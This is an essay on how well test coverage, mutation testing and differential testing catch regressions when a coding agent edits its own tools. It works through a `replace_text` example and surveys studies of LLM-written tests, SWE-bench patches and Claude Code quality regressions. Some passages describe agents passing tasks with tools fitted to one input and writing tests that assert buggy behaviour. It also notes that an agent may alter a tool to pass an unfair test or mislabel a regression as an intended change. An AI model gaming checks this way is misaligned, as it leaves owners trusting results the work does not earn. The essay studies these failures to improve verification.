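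The specification of `replace_text` has three rules, and the tests check each of them, so behavioural coverage is 3/3. The one-match test checks the rule that every other byte stays the same by comparing the whole file byte for byte. If the third rule instead named Unix and Windows line endings as separate requirements, coverage would be 3/4 with the same tests, because the measure depends on how finely the specification is divided.

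### Three kinds of coverage gap

The examples so far involve three kinds of gap: unexecuted code, unchecked results and undistinguished inputs.

Unexecuted code is the easiest to find. Suppose the agent makes the tool follow its second rule when the file is missing:

```python
    if not Path(path).exists():
        return "error: no such file"
```

None of the three tests uses a missing file, so the new reply never runs. Statement coverage falls to 6/7 (86%) and branch coverage to 3/4 (75%). Diff coverage is 1/2 (50%), which shows the gap much more clearly than the whole-tool figures.

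A result is unchecked if the tests run the code that produces it but would accept a wrong value. For example, suppose the owner requires the line numbers in the longer error message to be correct. The tests run the line that computes them, so statement coverage is 100%, but they check only that the reply begins with "error". Two more mutants, one that starts counting lines at 0 and one that lists the lines *without* a match, both survive, so the mutation score falls to 10/12 (83%).

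An undistinguished input belongs to a class that is important under the requirements but that the code handles with the same instructions as other inputs. The Windows file is an example, because it takes the tool through the same statements, branches and condition values as the Unix file in the one-match test. No measure calculated from those events can reveal that the suite lacks a Windows file.

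Mutation testing doesn't help here either. Its mutants are variations on the existing code, and the suite already detects all ten. Running it on the byte-based version before the edit would not have helped, because each mutant makes one small change and the agent made five. It replaced `read_bytes` and `write_bytes` and removed three calls to `encode`. Any one of these changes alone raises an exception, which the one-match test detects, but all five together produce a tool that works on Unix files. A special mutant that converts line endings would survive and show that the suite doesn't check them, but whoever wrote it would already have to know from the requirement, rather than the code, that line endings matter.

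Python's own library has code that treats carriage returns specially, but programmers normally measure coverage of their own code, not of the libraries it calls.

| Measure | Unexecuted code | Unchecked result | Undistinguished input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage | Yes, each at its own level of detail | No | No |
| Coverage of changed lines | Yes, in added lines | No | No |
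| Mutation score | Yes | Yes, if a mutant alters that result | No |
| Coverage of documented behaviours | If the documentation describes the behaviour | If the documentation describes the result | If the documentation names that class of input |

A test suite can get a perfect mutation score and still leave a result unchecked. A mutation tool would reveal the gap in `emptyArray` only if it replaced the shared array with a new one, which is not a usual mutation.

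*Silent Success* (2026), a paper about release checks that passed without running, describes a more general form of the problem. The checking methods it surveys test a claim against the cases someone supplies, but none establishes that those are the cases the claim is about. A coverage tool works from the code and the tests, so it can't establish this for a claim about files, such as "every other byte stays the same."

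### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Coverage could still be a useful guide if suites with high coverage usually detect more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested this on five Java systems in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They built 31,000 suites by drawing tests at random from each project and measured each suite's ability to detect faults by its mutation score.

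They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. They called a correlation below 0.4 low, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and 0.7 to 0.9 high. The correlation between coverage and fault detection was moderate to high across suites of all sizes, but typically low to moderate among suites with the same number of tests. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones.

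Fixing the size matters because a suite of a thousand tests usually runs more code than a suite of ten and also detects more faults. Coverage and fault detection would therefore rise together even if coverage contributed nothing beyond the number of tests.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) presented a different result at the same conference in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. Across many open-source projects, statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than the other kinds of coverage they tried. They argued that developers usually have a single suite to judge and seldom choose between many suites for one program.

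The two papers address different questions. A researcher who wants to know whether coverage gives any information beyond the number of tests has to hold that number fixed. A developer who wants to know whether a suite with 40% coverage is probably weak doesn't have to hold it fixed, because the suite may be weak precisely because it has too few tests.

Both studies judged test suites by the mutants they detected, so their results also depend on whether mutants resemble real faults. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) found that suites that detect more mutants tend to detect more real faults, independently of coverage. Papadakis and colleagues later reported that this relationship largely disappears when suite size is fixed.

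Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) returned to the problem of test suite size and proposed a measure called probabilistic coupling. It estimates the probability that a test suite will detect a particular fault if it meets a set of goals, such as running every line. Running both branches with proper assertions is a good goal for detecting a reversed comparison in `replace_text`, but a poor one for detecting lost carriage returns, since the three tests meet it and don't detect the fault.

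### Methods that do nothing

In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) looked for unchecked results with a much cruder mutation. They removed a method's entire body, leaving only a fixed return value if the method had to return something. They called a method pseudo-tested if every test that ran it still passed.

Their example is a class that keeps a running total, starting at 0, and can report whether the total is even. The test adds 6 and asserts that the total is even. The test runs every statement and branch, but it would also pass if the method that adds numbers did nothing, because 0 is even too.

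In six Java libraries with unit tests, an average of 11.41% of the methods that the tests ran were pseudo-tested. In eight projects with system tests, the average was 35.48%, and individual projects ranged from 6.4% to 71.4%. System tests run a large part of the program at once but often check only the final output.

Running a whole modified agent on a benchmark is a system test in this sense. One benchmark task may run most of the harness, but it checks only whether the agent solved the task. Coverage from such runs is therefore weaker evidence about a single tool than the same coverage from tests of that tool.

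Niedermayr and colleagues also sorted the pseudo-tested methods by importance, judging mainly by the methods' names. In 11 of the 14 projects, more than half were of medium or high importance. Some names may be misleading. Tests would presumably miss smaller faults more often than they miss the removal of a whole method.

### Suites written by language models

The early studies mostly examined tests that people had written. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with tests written by eleven language models. Some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings in total. The models wrote over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected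 method and failed on the buggy one.

The table shows correlations with the share of bugs detected when the models wrote their tests from the corrected code.

| Comparison | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Between model settings | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Between model settings, ten tests per suite | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Within one model | Typically below 0.2 | Below 0.4 |

The high values mean that models whose tests covered more branches also tended to detect more bugs. They come from only 13 data points and depend on how the averaging is done. Pooling all branches instead of averaging over methods lowers the value for branch coverage from 0.86 to 0.54.

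These values can help someone choose a model to write tests. Someone deciding whether to adopt an edit has one suite, usually from one model, so the within-model row is more relevant. Even that row compares suites for different methods, and some methods contain bugs that are harder to find, so it doesn't show whether adding coverage to a particular suite would improve it.

Across all the models, the number of tests had almost no correlation with the mutation score (about 0.03). Zhao, Zhou and Cohen attribute the difference from the 2014 result mainly to how the suites were created. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew suites of set sizes from a project-wide pool, so a larger suite almost automatically covered more of the project. A language model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, so a larger suite may only reflect a more complicated method.

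When the models wrote their tests from the buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison. For example, one Java function should treat two pieces of text as equal even if they are stored in different types of object, but the buggy version returned false when comparing "abc" stored in two types. Given that version, a model wrote a test asserting that the result should be false. The test runs the faulty code, so it counts toward coverage, but it passes with the bug and would fail if the bug were fixed.

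When an agent edits its own tools, it therefore matters whether it writes the tests before or after the edit. If it writes tests for `replace_text` after switching the tool from bytes to text, it may mistake the converted line endings for the intended result. Tests written for the byte-based version would record the behaviour that needs protecting, but also that version's bugs.

Coverage barely varied among the 4,000 Python test suites in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026). Ten model configurations generated the suites for 100 small classes, using four different prompts. The median suite had 100% line and branch coverage for every combination of model and prompt, while the average mutation score ranged from 84.3% to 96.2%. Across individual suites, mutation score correlated only weakly with line coverage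 (0.11) and branch coverage (0.10).

Those correlations are low partly because nearly every suite has 100% coverage, so coverage can't explain why some suites detect more mutants than others. The study therefore doesn't show that raising coverage from 20% to 80% would be useless. It does show that coverage can stop separating stronger suites from weaker ones when it becomes a target. Two of the four prompts explicitly asked for full line and branch coverage, and the models reached it.

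The results also exclude every suite on which mutation testing did not finish, which left suites for only 16.5% to 77.8% of the classes, depending on the model. Among the remaining suites, those with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31), so the length of an agent's suite is not a good sign of its strength either.

### Documented behaviours without tests

Paul and Holmes measured the gaps that code-based measures leave in ten established Java libraries. BFinder extracted 20,729 expected behaviours from 8,922 methods and reported 5,083 of them as untested. After comparing samples with human judgements, Paul and Holmes estimated that 71.3% of those reports were correct, which gives

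(5,083 / 20,729) × 0.713 ≈ 17.5%.

They consider this a lower limit, because BFinder may miss a behaviour or wrongly count it as checked by a test. The gaps often involved exceptions, side effects, and empty or missing inputs, all of which ordinary tests can check. Five of the gaps pointed to inconsistencies in the libraries themselves, which the developers fixed after Paul and Holmes reported them.

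At least one behaviour was untested in 38.2% of the methods with 100% line coverage and in 29.6% of the methods with a perfect mutation score. Paul and Holmes don't appear to correct these two figures for BFinder's false alarms the way they correct the 17.5% figure, so the true shares are probably lower. The correlation with behavioural coverage was 0.112 for line coverage and 0.377 for the mutation score. The mutation score's stronger correlation makes sense because, unlike line coverage, it depends on what the tests check.

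Even a library with high coverage can have expected behaviours that no test checks. A library for reading tables of data had 99.6% line coverage and a mutation score of 95%, yet at least 9.1% of its expected behaviours had no test. The largest share of untested behaviours, 29.3%, was in a charting library with only 56.5% line coverage.

The method covers only behaviours that a language model can find in the documentation and code. It would find the rule that `replace_text` leaves all other bytes unchanged, but it might well count the one-match test as sufficient coverage of that rule.

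### How much of their own changes agents test

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* examined what agents did when asked to change a project, whereas the studies of model-written suites asked models for tests. The sample had 532 pull requests in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of those that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests.

The researchers measured coverage for a smaller group of merged pull requests, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python, from projects they could build. Where agents had also changed tests, the researchers measured diff coverage with and without the test changes.

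| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with changes to both code and tests | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage without the agents' test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which coverage rose | 35.9% | 22.5% |

The average gains came from a minority of the pull requests. In Java, 42.2% of the pull requests without a gain already had full coverage. In Python, only 8% did, and 74.8% added new tests that ran no additional changed lines.

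The tests seem not to have loaded many of the changed Python files, which probably explains some of the Python gap. Python runs most import lines as soon as it loads a file, but 58.4% of the import lines that agents added never ran. Some of the unloaded files may have been stand-alone scripts, for which a missing test matters less than for a shared tool.

Error-handling code had particularly little coverage. Tests missed 81.0% of the added error-handling lines in Python and 86.0% in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Two of the three tests for `replace_text` concern refusals, and an agent relies on a correct refusal to know that its file is unchanged. An edit could break untested error handling without changing any test result.

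The Java projects in the coverage analysis were smaller than those in the full set, so the Java results may not apply to large projects. The Python projects were similar to the full set. Diff coverage records only whether a line ran, so the true share of changes with adequate tests is probably lower than these figures.

### Coverage in an acceptance rule

If no test runs a line, a fault confined to that line can't make a test fail. Low coverage is therefore direct evidence of a gap, unless the code serves no required behaviour, in which case the agent can delete it. High coverage doesn't show that the tests are adequate, because they can run every line without checking the results or without trying different inputs that run the same lines but need different results. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program and advise against using it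 as a quality target. An agent could meet a target by calling each function without checking the result.

An acceptance rule can instead use the measures to produce a list of questions about the edit:

- For each added line that no test runs, the agent adds a test or explains why the line needs none.
- For each surviving mutant of the changed code, a reviewer decides whether it breaks a requirement. If it does, the suite needs a stronger assertion or another test.
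- For each documented behaviour, someone lists the kinds of input to which it applies and checks that the suite includes them.

Only the last item could have led to a test of `replace_text` on a Windows file, and only if whoever compiled the list thought of line endings or looked at files from the tool's real use. The rule can reject an edit for low coverage, but high coverage shouldn't be enough to accept one, since the version that drops carriage returns scores 100%.

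## Edits that pass every test and still break something

A gap in test coverage does harm only when an edit breaks something the tests don't check. To find out how often that happens, researchers have rechecked agents' finished tools and patches with tests the agents never saw.

### Tools built for one task

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) studies agents that write their own tools. Each session in its benchmark, EvolveTool-Bench, has eleven tasks in a fixed order, and a tool written for one task stays available for the rest of the session. The first three tasks use supplied tools. Two more need a capability that no supplied tool has, such as decoding an unfamiliar binary format. The remaining tasks reuse that capability, combine it with others, return to it after the tool library has changed, or test it on malformed input.

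The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and each followed one of three procedures for making tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy saved the source code of every tool and ran each tool on 10 to 22 new inputs that tested the capability the agent had built it to provide.

| Procedure | Tools | Tools with no correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function once, without checking it | 119 | 119 |
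| Write a function, diagnose its faults and rewrite it | 19 | 19 |
| Decide whether a tool is needed, then write it | 84 | 77 |

On the new inputs, 215 of the 222 tools (96.8%) got nothing right. The agents still passed 31% to 34% of the graded tasks, and in an earlier run of the same benchmark, an agent that made no tools passed 33.7%. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy explain that a tool has to work on only one input to pass a task, and the agent has just fitted the tool to that input. The new inputs cover the whole capability.

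If the agent without tools did about as well, another explanation is that many of the passed tasks may not have depended on the new tools. About two-thirds of the graded tasks failed, so some of the 215 tools were probably wrong even on the task that prompted them. Nothing in the sessions checked the tools themselves, so the 96.8% is not the share of tools that passed a check and then failed a stricter one.

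Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also checked whether their suites were too hard. Hand-written reference programs passed every test in all 16 suites. The check exposed two test cases that no program could pass, and fixing them changed no tool's score. One tool, which validates records against a schema, got every new input right in all three repetitions, so the same model could sometimes meet the standard.

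These checks do not rule out a mismatch between a tool and its test suite. Whoever wrote the reference programs presumably knew what form of answer each suite required, but an agent may have written a helper that performs only one step. The paper's gallery of tools written by a larger model includes `compute_crc32`, which calculates a standard checksum but scores zero for correctness. If its suite tests the decoding of a whole file format, even a correct checksum would score zero.

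The evidence on larger models is limited. In a pilot with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, a session scored 95% on its tasks with a decoder that failed every new input. Other Sonnet tools handled half of their new inputs correctly, but the paper reports selected examples and no overall rate. The three procedures are also simplified. Two imitate published systems but leave out the reference tests those systems rely on.

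These tools were all new, so their failures are not regressions. The failures still matter for self-edits because an agent could later edit one of these tools, and a check that treated the old version's outputs as correct would then preserve the wrong answers.

### Patches that passed a benchmark

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches to existing software, written by three coding agents, that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When they ran all the projects' test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. This count excludes flaky tests and failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces.

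In one case, an agent had to make the web framework Django encode session data in an older format. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the encoding was incompatible with Django's existing function for decoding that format. Django had a test that covered the decoding function, but the benchmark did not run the file containing that test for this issue.

Faults that developer tests catch are the easiest to find, because the tests already exist. Wang and colleagues used differential testing to look for faults that no developer test catches.

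### Differential testing, step by step

Because a differential test compares two versions with each other, nobody has to work out the expected result in advance. Replaying past calls from the harness's log is one form of it, but the log may contain no Windows files. New inputs can fill that gap. For `replace_text`, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the contents of a file and the values of `old` and `new`.
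2. Write the same contents to disk before each version runs.
3. Record the reply, or the exception if there is one, and the bytes in the file afterwards.
4. Repeat the runs to make sure that each version behaves consistently.
5. Compare the records, and judge every difference against the specification.

The function `observe` carries out steps 2 and 3 for one version:

```python
def observe(tool, path, content, old, new):
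    path.write_bytes(content)
    try:
        reply = tool(path, old, new)
    except Exception as error:
        reply = type(error).__name__
    return reply, path.read_bytes()

def differs(old_tool, new_tool, path, content, old, new):
    return (observe(old_tool, path, content, old, new)
            != observe(new_tool, path, content, old, new))
```

The table compares the byte-based version with the text-based version that lists line numbers, on a Linux machine that reads text as UTF-8. The byte `\xe9` stands for "é" in an older encoding.

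| File before | Call | Byte-based version | Text-based version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `port = 80\r\nhost = a\r\n` | replace `80` with `8080` | "ok"; keeps both carriage returns | "ok"; drops both | Regression (third rule) |
| `caf\xe9 = 80\n` | replace `80` with `8080` | "ok" | `UnicodeDecodeError` | Regression (first rule) |
| `x = 1\ny = 1\n` | replace `1` with `2` | Short error | Error with line numbers | Intended change |
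| `port = 80\r\nhost = a\r\n` | replace `80\nhost` with `81\nhost` | Error | "ok" | Undecided |

The two versions behave differently on all four inputs, but only two of the differences are clear regressions. The file with `\xe9` exposes a second fault in the text-based version, which cannot read files in other encodings.

The last row is undecided because the specification requires `old` to occur in the file but does not define whether a line feed in `old` matches a Windows line ending. It might be reasonable for the call to work when the model receives file contents as text. The text-based version drops carriage returns here too, which breaks the third rule, but the owner still has to decide whether a correct tool should accept the call.

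Choosing inputs by hand works for a small function but not for a large project. Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, automates the choice:

1. It runs the project's tests and records the chain of calls from each test to any function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that belongs to the program itself becomes a target.
2. It shows a language model both patches, one target and the relevant code around it, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It does this for at most ten targets per patch and requests ten test files for each.
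3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two attempts to repair it.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. A test counts only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference between the agent's patch and the developers' patch in 260 of the 877 cases (29.6%). Of those 260 patches, 215 had passed all of the developers' tests.

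Wang and colleagues also tried two generators that write tests to cover as much code as possible. On 133 patches, the generators found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. The gap mostly reflects technical failures, since one generator produced tests for only 3 patches and the other for 40. Still, the tests for those 40 patches revealed no differences.

### When a difference is a fault

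Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and created a point with real coordinates, SymPy wrongly reported that the coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but SymPy then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, a case that none of the benchmark's tests covered.

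Eleven of the 22 wrong patches caused regressions like this one, resolving the issue but damaging something else. Six resolved the issue only for some inputs. Three made irrelevant changes that altered behaviour, and two contained plain coding errors. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22.

One undecided case came from the plotting library matplotlib, which could not save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch saved the figure without its canvas, the object that draws it, and left the canvas empty when the figure was loaded again. The developers' patch kept the canvas available after loading. The issue did not mention the canvas, so it did not show whether this difference mattered.

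If the sample is representative of all the differing patches, about 11% of the 877 patches were wrong. This estimate counts every undecided patch as right, so the true share could be much higher. The sample is small, and the agents date from around the start of 2025.

A self-edit usually has no developers' patch to compare against, so the old version has to serve as the reference, and intended changes also show up as differences. Declaring what the edit should change helps a reviewer separate intended differences from unintended ones. In the sample of 77, an unnecessary addition caused the difference in 27.3% of cases and a missing change in only 5.2%. Additions also accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches, so differences outside the declared scope deserve attention first.

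### Testing the tests with wrong patches

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. The first uses program slicing to look for code that no test runs. The slicer starts from the lines that the developers' fix changed, then traces back to the lines that affect them and forward to the lines they affect, within the same function or class. A coverage tool then identifies which of these lines no test runs, and a language model writes tests for them.

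This stage would add nothing for the text-based `replace_text`. The slice from the line that reads the file contains the whole function, because the comparison, both replies and the write all depend on the text that line reads. The three tests already run all of those lines.

The second stage looks for weak assertions and missing inputs. A language model writes patches that contain a subtle error but still pass the original tests. Three models then vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the developers' fix. If a wrong patch passes the current tests, another model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent patch fails, the tests are too strict, and a model loosens them.

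Asking a model for a plausible but wrong version of a tool is mutation testing with more realistic faults. Five changes switched `replace_text` from working on bytes to working on text. An ordinary mutation tool would make those changes only one at a time, but a model could make them all together.

Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, drawn from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The tests from UTBoost, the study that found the errors in SWE-bench's log parsers, rejected only 105 of the same patches. A low count of wrong patches may therefore mean that the tests were too weak to find more.

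Tests built from wrong patches exposed failures on more additional issues than tests written for coverage did. A first batch of generated tests exposed at least one failing patch on 190 of the 500 issues. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised the number to 198, and adding tests built from wrong patches raised it to 251.

The 19.8% figure needs some care because the rejected patches are not independent. On one Django issue, 25 of them failed to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only text passwords, so a single missing test input let all 25 pass. The reference patch does convert the password, but it is debatable whether the issue required this.

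Some of the new tests were also too strict at first. Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 issues demanded details specific to the developers' patch, and corrected them before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out those 53 issues altogether reduces the count to 1,683 (15.2%).

### Inputs taken from release notes

The text-based `replace_text` went wrong because the agent replaced one library function with another whose side effects it overlooked. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem through 73 tasks in which a program has to keep doing the same job after an upgrade of Python, Node.js (a system for running JavaScript) or the database program SQLite. Some upgrades cause an obvious error, while others silently change a result. For example, a program might print `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`.

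For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues wrote a menu of code fragments for each task. They could then run every possible repair and determine which ones were wrong. They compared several sets of inputs for deciding whether to release a repair:

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs accepted | Right repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical inputs and one written from the release note | 6.5% | 1.0% |
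| Typical inputs and up to three written by a language model | 7.0% | 1.0% |

The language model was given the release note and the requirement, but not the program, the possible repairs or the hidden tests. A separate checker could work from the same information when an agent edits its own tools. The researchers' own input had an advantage, because their rules required it to expose the fault in the unrepaired program.

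The percentages depend heavily on which repairs are tested. When Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs chosen because they matched the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of them still passed the check with the release-note input.

The check got worse when it left out inputs on which the language model judged that the old output was no longer required. Leaving them out was meant to avoid rejecting correct repairs. It did not prevent any such rejections, and the share of wrong repairs accepted rose from 7.0% to 15.7%. Many of the omitted inputs were the ones that exposed the unrepaired program. An agent that sorts its own differential test results could make the same mistake and label a regression as an intended change.

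Chen and colleagues also had three models write whole programs. The next table covers only the wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model | Accepted with typical inputs | Accepted with the release-note input added |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of these models, wrote few wrong programs, so its percentages are uncertain. They raise the possibility that stronger models make fewer mistakes but that a larger share of those mistakes gets past simple checks.

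A checker could apply the same method to `replace_text` by looking up each library function that the edit introduces and writing one input for each documented effect. According to Python's documentation, reading a file as text converts line endings and decodes bytes. Testing those two effects requires a file with Windows line endings and a file in another encoding, which are the two inputs that exposed regressions.

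### Faults that appear after later changes

Some faults have no effect until someone changes the program again. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two language models, made every later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the system's own earlier work.

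In one sequence of changes, Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model, had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. Python 3 has no `xrange` function, so the project's developers had defined that name once for the whole file. The agent replaced the name only in the places that the task used. Both solutions passed the tests for that change and the next one. The developers later added code that used `xrange` elsewhere in the file. When that code was added to the agent's version, `xrange` was undefined, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third change failed.

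Pan and colleagues describe the agent's change as repairing the symptoms. That judgement is partly hindsight, because the code that needed the definition did not exist at the time of the edit, so no regression test could have covered it.

Cases like this did not account for most of the trouble. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents completed the new task and kept all earlier tests passing in 33.6% of attempts from the developers' code and 19.6% from their own. The difference came from code that already failed earlier tests:

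| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row is automatic, because an inherited failure counts against the new attempt unless the agent repairs it. But the success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 percentage points lower than when the agent started from the developers' code. In one sequence, an agent's function lost the line endings when it split text into lines, and the agent then copied that logic into its next change.

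When all earlier tests passed, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage in building the next change on the agent's code rather than the developers'. This is the most favourable evidence here for regression tests. The agents could not see the tests, though. The sequences also end after three changes, so the study could have missed slower damage.

### Tests that reject correct edits

Stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, even if none of the other 362 had this fault. The 59.4% figure can't be extended to the full benchmark, because problems that models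 often fail are more likely to have unfair tests.

The same benchmark, or even a single test, can therefore be both too strict and too weak. The one-match test for `replace_text` would reject a correct version that replies "ok, line 1", but it accepts the version that drops carriage returns.

Using a reference program as the oracle makes this error more likely, because the reference contains choices that nobody required. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct. Forty-five were written differently from the developers' patches, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

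Rejecting a correct self-edit leaves the old tool in place, so a single mistake usually does little harm. Repeated mistakes do more harm because the agent uses up its budget on new attempts. Wu and colleagues warn that additional checks can reduce the number of correct repairs found within a fixed budget. An agent that can see an unfair test may also change a correct tool to pass it.

### From benchmark rates to another tool

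The percentages in these studies have different denominators. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues estimate what share of accepted patches is wrong. Chen and colleagues measure what share of wrong repairs a check accepts. To relate the two, let p be the share of proposed edits that are wrong, m the share of wrong edits that the tests accept, and f the share of right edits that they reject. Then

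share of accepted edits that are wrong = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − f)).

With Chen and colleagues' values for m and f, the result depends strongly on p:

| Inputs used in the check | Half of proposals wrong | One proposal in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only (m = 41.0%, f = 1.0%) | 29.3% | 4.4% |
| With the release-note input (m = 6.5%, f = 1.0%) | 6.2% | 0.7% |

Tests that are adequate for an agent that rarely proposes bad edits can therefore be inadequate for one that often does. The Darwin Gödel Machine generated many broken versions, which shows that bad edits can be frequent when an agent edits its own tools.

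An owner of `replace_text` cannot assume that 11% or 20% of its accepted edits are wrong. The tool is much smaller than Django or SymPy, its rules are explicit, and the old version is available for comparison. But it has only three tests, while those projects have large suites built up over many years. The SWE-bench figures also include patches that did not fully resolve their issue, which is a different fault from losing old behaviour.

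The owner can estimate m by running the suite on a collection of known bad edits and counting how many it accepts. The text-based version belongs in the collection because the three tests accept it. The estimate is useful only if the collection resembles the mistakes the agent makes. A collection built from faults the suite has already caught would make m look too low.

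## When the behaviour depends on a language model

A faulty version of `replace_text` produces the wrong file every time it is given an input that triggers the fault, so one good test can expose it. Much of a harness has no output of this kind. Its prompts, tool descriptions and error messages are input for a language model, and they work only if the model then acts well. In their survey of 355 papers, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's behaviour as a product of both the model and the software around it. They note that an agent's steps can vary between runs, and that changing a prompt, model or interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted.

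The longer error message from `replace_text`, which includes line numbers, could make the agent worse. A file contains `x = 1` and `y = 1`, and the agent has to set `y` to 2. It calls the tool to replace `1` with `2`, and the tool returns an error because `1` occurs twice. The agent should now try again with `y = 1`. It might do so in 95 of 100 runs after the short message but in only 80 of 100 after the longer one, because the model sometimes passes a line number as the text to replace. The tool would still follow its specification in all 200 runs and pass every unit test.

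The required behaviour here is a rate. Write p(A, x) for the probability that agent A, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, succeeds on task x. An edit that turns A into A′ preserves the agent's quality on a set of tasks if

p(A′, x) ≥ p(A, x) − δ for every task x in the set,

where δ is the loss that the owner will tolerate. An edit that breaks this condition causes a quality regression. No single run settles the value of p.

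### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes three such regressions in Claude Code. Users had complained for weeks that the agent had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three edits to the harness and found that the model service had not changed.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Result of the checks before release |
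|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Old reasoning disappears from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Passed |
| A new prompt line limits the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 | No loss in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort because at high effort the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that quality would drop slightly, but misjudged how much users would mind. Most users stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

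The fault in idle sessions was an ordinary programming error. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its edits and tool calls are available on later turns. A cache stores the processed conversation to reduce the work needed for the next request, but drops it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after an hour, the service would have to process the whole conversation again anyway, so Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once at that point. The code also removed it on every later turn. Each request then kept only the latest block of reasoning, and Claude continued with less and less record of why it had acted. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated removals also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

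This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the people trying to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Given all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

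The prompt line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The post doesn't give the number of tasks or runs. A small drop in one evaluation out of several could be due to chance, though a matching drop on two models makes that less likely.

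The three changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither internal use nor the usual evaluations reproduced it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also uses a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. More of its staff will use the exact public version, and its code reviewer will be able to read more repositories.

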